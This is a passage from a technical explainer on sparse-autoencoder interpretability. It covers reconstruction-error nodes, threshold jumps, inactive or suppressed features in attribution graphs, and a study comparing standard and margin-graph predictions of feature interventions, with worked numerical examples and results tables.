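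With the prompts swapped, the estimate through v is −0.6 instead of −0.8, as before, and the estimate through the error is 0 instead of +0.2. The total is again correct.

### Two jumps that cancel

The same cancellation occurs no matter how small the move across the threshold is. In the table, the amount of d in the activation vector rises from 0.49 to 0.51, crossing the feature's threshold of 0.5.

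| Score | Coefficient | Amount of d in the error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Just below 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Just above 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

At the threshold, the coefficient jumps by 0.50 and the error drops by 0.50. Over the whole move, the coefficient gains 0.51 and the error loses 0.49, so their sum rises by 0.02, the same amount as the activation vector. The error's weak derivative therefore has a spike of area −0.5, which cancels the spike of area +0.5 in the coefficient's. Away from the threshold, one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 0.

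The jumps in the reconstruction and the error cancel even if the feature shouldn't have switched on. Suppose it scores 0.50 although the activation vector contains none of d. Switching on then makes the reconstruction worse by adding 0.50 × d, but the error goes from 0 to −0.50 × d, so the two changes still cancel. Under TopK, when two features swap at a cutoff of 0.52, the reconstruction gains 0.52 of one direction and loses 0.52 of the other, and the error changes by the opposite amounts.

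### Recomputing or freezing the error

Whether later layers receive the jump depends on how the researcher handles the error after an intervention. Suppose an intervention on an earlier layer raises the score from 0.49 to 0.51. If the researcher recomputes the error, it falls to zero and the later layers receive 0.51 × d, as they would in the original model, so the analysed model has no jump.

If the researcher instead freezes the error at its old value of 0.49 × d and adds the feature's new output of 0.51 × d, the later layers receive 1.00 × d, nearly twice the right amount. The frozen error still includes the feature's old contribution, so that contribution counts twice.

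| Change in score | Change passed on, error recomputed | Change passed on, error frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.51 | +0.02 | +0.51 |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | −0.02 | −0.51 |

In the second row, the frozen error is zero because the feature was active at the start. When the feature switches off, its direction disappears, although the original model would still have 0.49 units of it. The jump is real in a model with frozen errors, and an exact intervention on that model would measure it.

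Freezing the error is still the right choice when the intervention edits an SAE coefficient. A recomputed error would cancel the edit, for the same reason that it gave every feature a gradient of zero in the earlier discussion of stop-gradients. *FoldSAE* (2025), which steers the protein-design model RFdiffusion with an SAE, freezes the error. It reconstructs the activations without the edit, records the error, reconstructs them with the edit, and adds the recorded error back. Without that last step, the SAE's reconstruction error would also reach the later parts of the model and could degrade the output by itself.

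*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does the equivalent for an image model. It keeps the original activation vector and adds only the change in the chosen feature, (f′ − f) × d, which gives the same vector as adding the old error to the edited reconstruction. This step involves no threshold, because the researcher sets the coefficient directly and the encoder doesn't run again. The edit does affect the scores at each later SAE, so the researcher again has to choose between freezing and recomputing there.

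In a sparse feature circuit, the later errors depend on the earlier nodes, so a node's total effect includes how those errors respond. But the exact effect of a single edge is computed with the other nodes, including the error, held at their clean values. That is why the exact effect through v was 0.8 in the teacher example, while the total effect of u was 0.6.

Attribution graphs hold all the errors constant. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from a local replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. A transcoder's error is the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction, and the local model adds this error as a constant at each layer and token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the local model behaves identically to the original only on the given input. An intervention would change the correct error, and finding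 the new one would require running the original MLP again.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how far the local model diverges from the original by making the same perturbations in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Frozen errors must account for some of this, since the original model has none. But the local model also freezes the normalisation, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why the sizes of the changes were so far off.

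### Tracing an effect into the error

Marks and colleagues compute edges into error nodes as well as out of them, so the effect missing between u and v still appears in their circuit. The reader can see that u matters and that some of its effect passes through the unexplained part of the activation, but can't tell what the error node represents.

In an attribution graph, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". An earlier feature can still have edges to later features through the residual stream and the frozen attention. But if it also changes an MLP's output in a way that the transcoder's active features don't capture, the graph has no edge for that effect. This happens when a transcoder feature is just below its threshold. Its share of the MLP's output enters the graph as a constant with no incoming edges. Adding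 the missing edges would require differentiating the original MLP, whose nonlinearity the transcoder is meant to bypass.

### How much passes through error nodes

Marks and colleagues report that the error in their Pythia-70M SAEs is 1 to 15 percent of the variance, though an earlier version of the paper lists 17 percent for one attention layer. These percentages are a poor guide to how much the error affects the model's predictions. In that attention layer, replacing the true output with the reconstruction raised the prediction loss by only 0.01. In one residual stream layer, the error was 4 percent of the variance, but the same replacement raised the loss by 0.58. This is probably because an attention output is only one addition to the residual stream, while the residual stream vector carries everything the later layers receive.

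Marks and colleagues tested circuits for subject-verb agreement with different sets of error nodes removed. Removing the residual stream errors severely reduced performance, and even large circuits could not restore it fully. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage. But the error nodes weren't enough for the task by themselves, since ablating a few important features eliminated the model's performance even with every error node left in place.

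The SAEs used ReLU, so hard thresholds can't have caused these results. A ReLU feature whose pre-activation is below zero can also leave its contribution in the error, but its activation doesn't jump when it switches on. The error node also absorbs whatever the active coefficients lose to shrinkage.

For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* defines them clearly:

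- The completeness score is the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than errors. The average gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the fraction of influence that runs all the way from the input tokens to the output without involving an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues compare ordinary transcoders, which each predict the MLP output of one layer, with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. For one prompt, the cross-layer graph has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The per-layer graph has almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

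The gap comes largely from path length. If every node gets 80 percent of its input from non-error nodes, a two-step path keeps 64 percent of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41 percent. On a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 for the cross-layer graph and 3.7 for the per-layer graph. As a rough check, 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. A long explanation can therefore lose most of its influence to error nodes, which have no cause in the graph, even when errors supply only about a fifth of each node's input.

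Both scores depend on the choice of prompts and units. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured them on 300 conversations and found that both rose with conversation length, but it does not establish why. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons has a perfect replacement score of 1.0, because nothing is left for error nodes to absorb. A high score therefore means that the graph is missing little of the computation, but its units may still be impossible to interpret.

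Pruning also lowers the scores, because Ameisen and colleagues count the removed features as error even though those features are known. In one example, the default pruning reduces a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Sometimes error nodes dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and random capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They attribute this to the text being unlike what the transcoder saw in training. The failure is awkward because safety researchers would especially want to know why a model refused or complied when a request was disguised.

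### What the error contains

Most evidence about what the error contains comes from Engels, Smith and Tegmark's *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They studied JumpReLU SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, so the errors include the effects of hard selection. They fitted a linear regression on about 247,000 activation vectors to predict each SAE's error from the vector. The regression explained 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE.

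If the SAE has never learned some features, their contributions stay in the error on every input, and a linear map should be able to predict them. Engels and colleagues therefore separate the linearly predictable part of the error from the rest. As SAEs grew from about 16,000 to a million features, with roughly 60 active at a time, the nonlinear part stayed almost constant while the linear part shrank, which suggests that the linear part includes features that larger SAEs learn.

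They fitted curves to these results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the percentages of the activation's variance that the curves imply. "Absent features" is the part that disappears as the SAE grows.

| Features in the SAE | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 31.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 21.9 |
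| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 18.6 |

The nonlinear part of the error seems to differ in kind from the linear part. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both parts raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

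They also used linear regression to test whether the error could be traced to SAE outputs from the preceding layer and its components. These outputs predicted only 6 to 10 percent of the error. The regression could miss nonlinear dependence, but by this measure most of the error has no simple source among known upstream features.

The error can also be larger than its share of the total variance suggests. In some models, one direction of the activation vector takes very large values and accounts for almost all of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well explains most of the variance regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but miss 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active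 features missed between 12 and 33 percent of this variance.

### Thresholds or missing features?

An error node can hold part of a feature because the SAE never learned the feature, or because the SAE learned it but the selection rule excluded it. A larger or better-trained SAE might fix the first problem, but the second is inherent to using a threshold.

Some of the error comes from features that SAEs never learn. O'Neill and colleagues cite the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list all the London boroughs, although an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them. Their own medical SAEs kept the JumpReLU design and had about as many features as the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. On medical text, the medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance, and a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. Training on one subject thus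 recovered features that the general SAEs had missed, even with hard thresholds still in place.

The effect of thresholds is harder to isolate. A feature that the SAE has learned contributes to the error only while it is inactive, so with a threshold of 0.5 its contribution rises with the score to 0.5 and then drops to zero. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear regression on the score explains 20 percent of the variation in this error, while it would explain all of the error from an unlearned feature. Errors caused by thresholds should therefore fall mostly in the nonlinear part. Consistent with this, Engels and colleagues found less nonlinear error in SAEs with more active features. But those SAEs also learned different features, and the activations may contain structure that no sum of a few directions can describe, so the nonlinear share does not measure the threshold's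 effect.

In the nearest thing to a direct test, Engels and colleagues replaced each SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm for choosing features and their coefficients. They kept the learned directions and the number of active features on each input. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear error nearly unchanged. Encoder mistakes therefore explain little of the error. The experiment doesn't show how much comes from the limit on the number of active features, because gradient pursuit had the same limit. Engels and colleagues attribute the remaining nonlinear error to the learned directions and the sparsity limit together.

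Removing the limit on active features would lower the error, but that wouldn't prove the newly active features were present in the activation. An SAE has thousands more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, so with enough of them active it could reconstruct almost any vector, including one made of features it never learned.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have measured how much of an SAE's error comes from thresholds and how much from features it never learned. A researcher could measure both in artificial data, where the true features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used such data to test whether SAEs find the true features. In its more realistic setting, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the true features, and JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (a nested design) recovered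 7 to 9 percent. An unlearned feature therefore doesn't always end up in the error, because an SAE can partly reconstruct it from other directions.

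## What becomes of inactive features in attribution graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs avoid the jump in a feature's activation by taking derivatives of its encoder score, before the threshold is applied. This gives an exact breakdown of what contributed to the score, but by default it covers only features that are active on the prompt. An inactive feature has no node, even if its inactivity explains the output.

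### Splitting a score into its sources

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), the active features, the error nodes and the logits of the most likely next tokens. The features come from transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, so the MLP's nonlinearity no longer lies between one feature and the next.

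That leaves attention and normalisation. Attention weights depend on the activations, and so does the number by which normalisation divides a vector. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at their values on the prompt. A feature's output then reaches a later encoder only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the later encoder score is a linear sum of earlier contributions. The edge from feature u to feature v is

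edge = fᵤ × (wᵥ · J dᵤ)

Here fᵤ is u's coefficient. The bracketed term is the change in v's score per unit of u. It has the same form as in sparse feature circuits, but J now covers only routes through the frozen attention and the residual stream. Stop-gradients on the MLP outputs block routes through a third feature. In a cross-layer transcoder, u writes to several layers, and the formula sums one such term for each layer it writes to before v.

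One backward pass finds all the edges into v. It starts with v's encoder row at the input of v's MLP and carries it back to every earlier layer. There, the dot product of the resulting vector with each source's decoder vector gives the bracketed term. The edges add up to v's score, apart from fixed bias terms. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which builds such graphs for image generators, collects the bias terms in one constant per target.

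In the earlier example, the plural-noun feature u has a coefficient of 2 on "The teachers" and raises v's score by 0.6 per unit. The edge is therefore 1.2, and other sources supply the remaining 0.4 of v's score of 1.6. So u accounts for 75 percent of the score, but removing it would reduce v's coefficient to zero, because a score of 0.4 is below v's threshold of 1. The edge gives the correct change in score but doesn't include v's margin above the threshold, here 0.6, which determines whether that change switches v off.

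Stopping before the threshold makes no difference for an active feature, because its coefficient equals its score. It matters only for inactive features, which attribution graphs leave out by default.

Influence scores for longer paths again assume that no feature switches on or off. To estimate a node's influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. They then multiply the edges along each path and add up the paths. If the scaled edge from u to v is 0.75 and v supplies 40 percent of the input to the logit for "are", the path from u through v gets an influence of 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. But removing u would switch v off, which would remove all of v's 40 percent.

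### A feature that explains the output by staying off

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologises and says it can't find a record of such a person. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the difference to a group of "can't answer" features. These are on by default because they are activated by features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When a name is familiar, features for known entities and known answers lower the scores of the "can't answer" features.

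The table illustrates this with invented numbers for one "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1.

| Contribution to the score | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Unfamiliar-name features | +1.0 | 0 |
| Known-name features | 0 | −2.5 |
| Encoder score | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient | 4.0 | 0 |

The feature has a node on the Batkin prompt, where a reader can follow the path from it to the apology, but it has no node on the Jordan prompt. The default graph for the Jordan prompt can show how "Michael Jordan" leads to "Basketball", but not why the model didn't apologise. The known-name features are active and can appear in the graph, but the most important edge here, the −2.5, is missing because the feature it leads to has no node.

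The breakdown in the Jordan column is as exact as the one in the Batkin column. Mazur and colleagues decompose the score instead of the coefficient partly because the score "remains informative even when the feature is inactive". But the breakdown doesn't by itself give the effect of removing the suppression. Without the known-name features, the score would rise by 2.5, from 0.5 to 3.0, and the coefficient would rise by 3.0, from zero. A default graph can show suppression that only partly worked, as a negative edge into an active feature, but not suppression that keeps a feature inactive.

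Lindsey and colleagues found the suppression because they already had the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt. They traced back from those features on the Jordan prompt, where all of them were inactive or weaker, and found inhibitory edges from the known-entity and known-answer features. To test this mechanism, they activated the known-name features on the Batkin prompt, which made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

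The same circuit seems to explain a mistake the model made. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the known-answer and known-entity features, the model eventually declined to answer. To understand the false answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were too weak to prevent it.

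Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline to answer. The interventions that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal coefficients, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Large interventions are also more likely to switch other features on or off, which the graph doesn't predict.

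### Finding the inactive features that matter

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Nearly all the rest are inactive for uninteresting reasons, such as being unrelated to the text. It is hard to find the few that would have been active if something hadn't suppressed them.

Ameisen and colleagues expect comparisons between pairs of prompts to be central to future work. A researcher runs two similar prompts, keeps every feature active on at least one, and looks for what suppressed it on the other. They found the "can't answer" features this way. The method requires a second prompt that differs in the right way, so the researcher must already suspect that, say, familiarity with the name matters. It also misses any feature suppressed on both prompts.

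Researchers can also use a second prompt to find features to activate artificially. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They inhibited the Texas features and strongly activated California features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 percent. This shows that the California features can change the answer, but not that anything was suppressing them on the Dallas prompt.

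A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, which takes one more backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this gives up much of the appeal of attribution graphs, their ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for.

Their third proposal, which they didn't test, is to ablate active features and collect the inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from being active. This requires no second prompt or suspected feature. The edge formula shows how it could work in the frozen model. If we ignore knock-on effects, removing a source subtracts its edge from the target's score. In the Jordan column, removing the −2.5 raises the score from 0.5 to 3.0, past the threshold, so the feature would qualify if a single known-name feature supplied the whole −2.5.

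Passing one source's decoder vector forward through the frozen model once gives the change in every later score, so the search does not need to test each inactive feature separately. The number of passes depends on how many features are active. At 235 per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features in total.

Redundancy is a bigger obstacle than compute. Suppose two known-name features each contribute −2.2, so that the score is 3.0 − 4.4 = −1.4. Removing either one raises the score only to 0.8, still below the threshold, so the search misses the inactive feature. Such redundancy is probably common, since Ameisen and colleagues often find several features with similar roles in one graph and group them into "supernodes". Testing every pair among 4,700 features would take about 11 million ablations. Ablating whole supernodes would take far fewer, but researchers mostly form those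 groups by hand.

The search would also produce false positives, because the model never uses many of the large weights between features. Ameisen and colleagues examined these weights over about 150 million tokens of text and found that a significant share of even the largest positive ones connected features that were never active together, a phenomenon they call interference.

Filtering out interference can also remove the suppression a researcher is looking for. One of their filters multiplies the weight between features i and j by

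(average of fᵢ × fⱼ) / (average of fⱼ)

If feature i always switches feature j off, the two are never active together, so the product fᵢ × fⱼ and the filtered weight are always zero. Studying weights across many prompts therefore doesn't solve the problem either. A 2025 review of circuit tracing by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organisations still listed how to identify important suppressive edges as an open question.

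### What current tools include

The open-source library circuit-tracer follows the same construction. According to its PyPI page for version 0.5.0, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, it computes the effect of each "non-zero transcoder feature", error node and input token on the other features and the output. Users can choose their own target logits or directions, but the page mentions no option for adding inactive features.

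The default limit is 7,500 feature nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* justifies this limit by saying that the remaining features are unlikely to matter and that large graphs are hard to fit in memory. With this limit, attribution takes seconds on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two on one with 14 billion. The limit applies only to active features, so raising it wouldn't add any suppressed features to the graph.

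Hanna and colleagues describe how a user of the library can set any feature to any value on any prompt without building a graph first. A researcher can therefore test a suspected inactive feature by switching it on and measuring the exact result, but the library does not help them find such features.

Most of the transcoders that Hanna and colleagues list for the library use ReLU. Graphs built with these transcoders also omit suppressed features, although a suppressed feature's coefficient would rise continuously from zero as the suppression lifted.

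Neuronpedia (2026) announced that circuit-tracer had added support for TopK transcoders, in which a feature can also be off because other features score higher. In the earlier example with k = 2 and scores of 1.0, 0.52 and 0.50, the third feature is off only because the second has a slightly higher score. All the edges into the third feature could be positive, so even a researcher who added it to the graph by hand might find nothing suppressing it. Since both scores are linear sums, the researcher could subtract one feature's breakdown from the other's to see which sources put the second feature ahead by 0.02, a comparison that an ordinary edge list doesn't include.

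Other work from 2026 also leaves inactive features out of the graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds its graphs from token embeddings, active features and output logits. Mazur and colleagues go further than usual by allowing an inactive target, but they admit only active features as sources. Excluding inactive sources is reasonable for direct effects, since a feature with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing to a later score. But the graph can then show why the target is off and still omit a suppressed feature in the middle of a path. For example, if a known name suppresses an "unfamiliar name" feature that would otherwise have activated "can't answer", a graph traced back from "can't answer" doesn't contain that step.

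### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs against the original model by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recording how later features changed. The influence of one feature on another, as computed from the graph, had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Pairs with high influence therefore usually had large measured effects, but the correlation doesn't test the predicted sizes because it compares only rankings.

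The test also excludes features that switch on. Ameisen and colleagues divided each measured effect by the later feature's original coefficient, which is impossible if that coefficient was zero. They mention that initially inactive components could counteract an ablation. This could affect the active features and lower the correlation, but the result doesn't show how often it happened.

Some of the agreement is nearly automatic because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on a later encoder score is the same linear product that defines the edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard knock-on effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, as the real test. Unlike direct effects, knock-on effects depend on whether the second feature stays on.

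The other test, mentioned earlier, compares how the original model and the local replacement model respond to the same perturbations. One layer after the perturbation, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal length with that cosine similarity would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a difference in direction alone could account for the error. Over further layers, the directions drifted apart gradually, while the sizes became badly mismatched, especially with larger transcoders.

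Unlike the graph, the local replacement model reapplies its thresholds after a perturbation, so inactive features can switch on. The experiment therefore measures how closely the replacement model imitates the original, not how well a graph's fixed edges predict either one. Switching contributes to the discrepancy between the two models because the errors are held constant, but so do the frozen normalisation and any difference between the transcoder's computation and the MLP's. Attention contributes nothing, because Ameisen and colleagues froze it in both models. Neither the correlation of 0.72 nor the one-layer figures isolate the error from switching. Isolating it would require comparing a prediction that keeps the set of active features fixed with one that lets features switch, with everything else the same.

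## How large is the error, and does selecting features again remove it?

Li's November 2026 study found that the usual first-order prediction gets most of the change in the next layer's coefficients wrong when one feature is removed from a TopK SAE. Estimating every later feature's encoder score and then reapplying the TopK rule removed most of that error, but the improved coefficients predicted the model's output less accurately than the original first-order ones. The study appears to be the only published one to check such predictions against exact interventions across a hard selection rule.

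### The measurement

Each test uses two SAEs, one on the residual stream at some layer and one at the next layer. Li takes a feature that is active in the earlier SAE and multiplies its coefficient by 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Running the block between the two layers (attention and an MLP) on the altered activation vector gives the later SAE's exact new coefficients. Li compares these with a prediction that uses only derivatives from before the intervention:

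relative error = length of (predicted change − exact change) / length of exact change

Both changes are vectors with one entry per later feature. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change at all scores 1.

Five of the pairs are public TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each. Four belong to versions of the 6-layer Pythia-70M and keep 16 features active. The fifth belongs to the 12-layer Pythia-160M and keeps 32 active. A sixth public pair uses ReLU, so its coefficients can't jump. Li also trained eight pairs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 features and 32 kept active, to see how much the results depend on the training run.

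Most of the detailed results are for the public pair at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, called the main pair below. Li intervened on all 16 active features at each of 512 positions in held-out text, or 8,192 interventions per scaling factor.

### How often features switch

On the public TopK pairs, zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Halving its coefficient did so in 56 to 71 percent, and reducing it by 10 percent did so in 19 to 25 percent. When the selection changed on the main pair, an average of about two features switched on and two switched off.

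Li found that the closest inactive feature was typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff, in residual stream units, so a slight disturbance could activate it. At the median, the coefficient of a feature that switched on or off changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its encoder score.

In the ablations that altered the selection, features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in the coefficients. Features that switched on, for which the usual prediction is always zero, accounted for 33 to 39 percent.

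On the ReLU pair, zeroing a feature also made at least one later feature cross zero in 69 percent of cases, but those features accounted for only 5 percent of the squared change. Switching was therefore common under both rules, but it contributed little to the change where the coefficients were continuous. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two kinds of SAE came from different training recipes. The ReLU SAE also had about 87 active features per position instead of 16, so removing one of them was probably a smaller disturbance.

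### Applying the selection rule again

Li calls the usual prediction the standard graph. It adds the predicted score changes to the coefficients of features that were already active and leaves all the others at zero. Li's alternative, the margin graph, takes its name from the margin, the distance a score must move before its feature switches. It works in five steps:

1. Run the model once and record all the later SAE's encoder scores, including those of inactive features.
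2. For each active earlier feature, compute how the later activation vector moves as that feature's coefficient rises. This takes one Jacobian-vector product, a forward calculation of derivatives along a single direction.
3. Multiply that movement by every encoder row to get the rate at which each later score changes.
4. Multiply the rates by the intervention's change in the coefficient and add the results to the recorded scores.
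5. Apply TopK to the new scores.

In the earlier example with k = 2 and scores of 1.0, 0.52 and 0.50, if an intervention lowers the second score by 0.04, the third feature replaces the second. The table also includes a halfway method, which updates all the scores but compares them with the old cutoff of 0.52.

| Method | Predicted coefficients | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard graph | 1.0, 0.48, 0 | 0.96 |
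| New scores, old cutoff | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| Margin graph | 1.0, 0, 0.50 | 0 |

Using the old cutoff of 0.52 correctly removes the second feature but wrongly excludes the third, whose value is 0.50. The cutoff has fallen, and detecting this requires ranking the features again.

The margin graph is exact whenever the block is affine along the intervention, meaning that equal steps in the earlier coefficient always move the later activation vector by the same amount in the same direction. The derivative then predicts exactly how that vector moves. Each encoder score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, so the predicted scores are exact too, and applying TopK to them gives the correct coefficients. Any error in the margin graph therefore comes from curvature in the block's attention, normalisation and MLP.

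Near the cutoff, a little curvature can cause a large error. Suppose the second score actually falls to 0.51, but the derivative predicts 0.49. No feature switches, but the margin graph predicts a swap, and its error is 71 times the true change. The standard graph's error is only twice the true change. Selecting features again therefore fixes the error from real switches but introduces some false switches, and only measurement can show which matters more.

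### How much of the error disappears

The table gives median relative errors, with the TopK pairs first.

| SAE pair | Zeroed: standard | Zeroed: margin | Halved: standard | Halved: margin | × 0.9: standard | × 0.9: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 (main) | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1–2 | 0.803 | 0.073 | 0.612 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
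| Pythia-70M, layers 4–5 | 0.784 | 0.106 | 0.780 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, deduplicated training text, layers 3–4 | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.781 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.759 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Li's own, layers 3–4 | 0.842 | 0.050 | 0.866 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ReLU, layers 3–4 | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

On the main pair, selecting features again cut the error after zeroing a feature from 0.739 to 0.121, a reduction of 84 percent. The standard graph's error was closer to the error from predicting no change than to zero. On the ReLU pair, the standard graph's error was already small.

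The low errors at a factor of 0.9 are a little misleading. About four in five of those interventions don't switch any features on or off, so the median error reflects a case where no coefficient jumps. In the remaining fifth, at least one coefficient jumps but the standard graph predicts only a tiny change, and its relative error is probably close to 1.

Li tested the halfway method from the example, which uses new scores with the old cutoff, to find out how much of the gain comes from ranking the features again. With the three scaling factors pooled, the median error on the main pair was 0.564 for the standard graph, 0.516 for the halfway method, and 0.033 for the margin graph. Knowing the inactive features' scores therefore helps little without a new cutoff. This result is specific to TopK. A JumpReLU threshold doesn't change during an intervention, so comparing the new scores with the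 old thresholds would be correct there.

Improving the derivatives doesn't help much either, unless the features are selected again. Kramár and colleagues proposed a correction for saturated attention that recomputes the attention weights exactly and approximates the rest of the block to first order. On the main pair, it lowered the pooled error only from 0.564 to 0.552. Applying TopK again as well lowered the error to 0.024. So on this pair, nearly all of the standard graph's error came from the jumps rather than the curvature that earlier corrections targeted.

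Integrated gradients (IG), which average the slope along the intervention's path, did even better, with a median error of about 0.00003 when using five points per intervention and selecting features again at the end. This is consistent with the earlier finding that IG misses the jump, because here IG estimates only the encoder scores, which change smoothly, and the jump comes from applying TopK afterwards.

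### Which features will switch on?

On the main pair, 82 percent of the features that the margin graph predicted would switch on did so, and these predictions included 83 percent of all the features that switched on. Simpler rules did much worse, even though Li supplied the number of features to choose. Picking the inactive features closest to the cutoff was right 43 percent of the time. Picking those with the largest predicted rise in score was right 3 percent of the time, presumably because most of them start too far below the cutoff to reach it. A list of near-threshold features from a single forward pass is therefore a starting point, but most of its entries would be wrong.

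Li also derived a test for when to trust a prediction that a feature is active or inactive. The prediction must be correct if the feature's predicted margin is larger than the combined error that curvature could cause in its score and its nearest competitor's. Li's practical version of the test, which also rejects very large interventions, accepted about 668 million predictions, all of them correct.

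That number is less impressive than it looks because almost all of an SAE's features are inactive and far from the cutoff. The test accepted 59 to 87 percent of all predicted states but only 32 to 57 percent of predictions that a feature would be active. Li also estimated the block's curvature from three points on the path, so the test could in principle miss a sharper bend between those points.

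### Removing several features at once

Larger interventions take the model further from the point where the derivatives hold. As Li zeroed more features at once on the main pair, the margin graph's advantage shrank and then reversed.

| Features zeroed together | Standard graph | Margin graph | IG with five points, then TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.0011 |
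| 8 | 0.578 | 0.498 | 0.0034 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.124 |

The last row is an extreme case because 16 features are the main pair's entire active set. In Li's own SAEs, where 16 features are half of the active set, the margin graph still had the lower error, 0.458 against 0.551. Researchers sometimes remove many features at once, for example when they test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values. For interventions of that size, a single derivative at the starting point predicts the later scores poorly, and selecting features again can't correct this.

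### Is the prediction faster than the exact answer?

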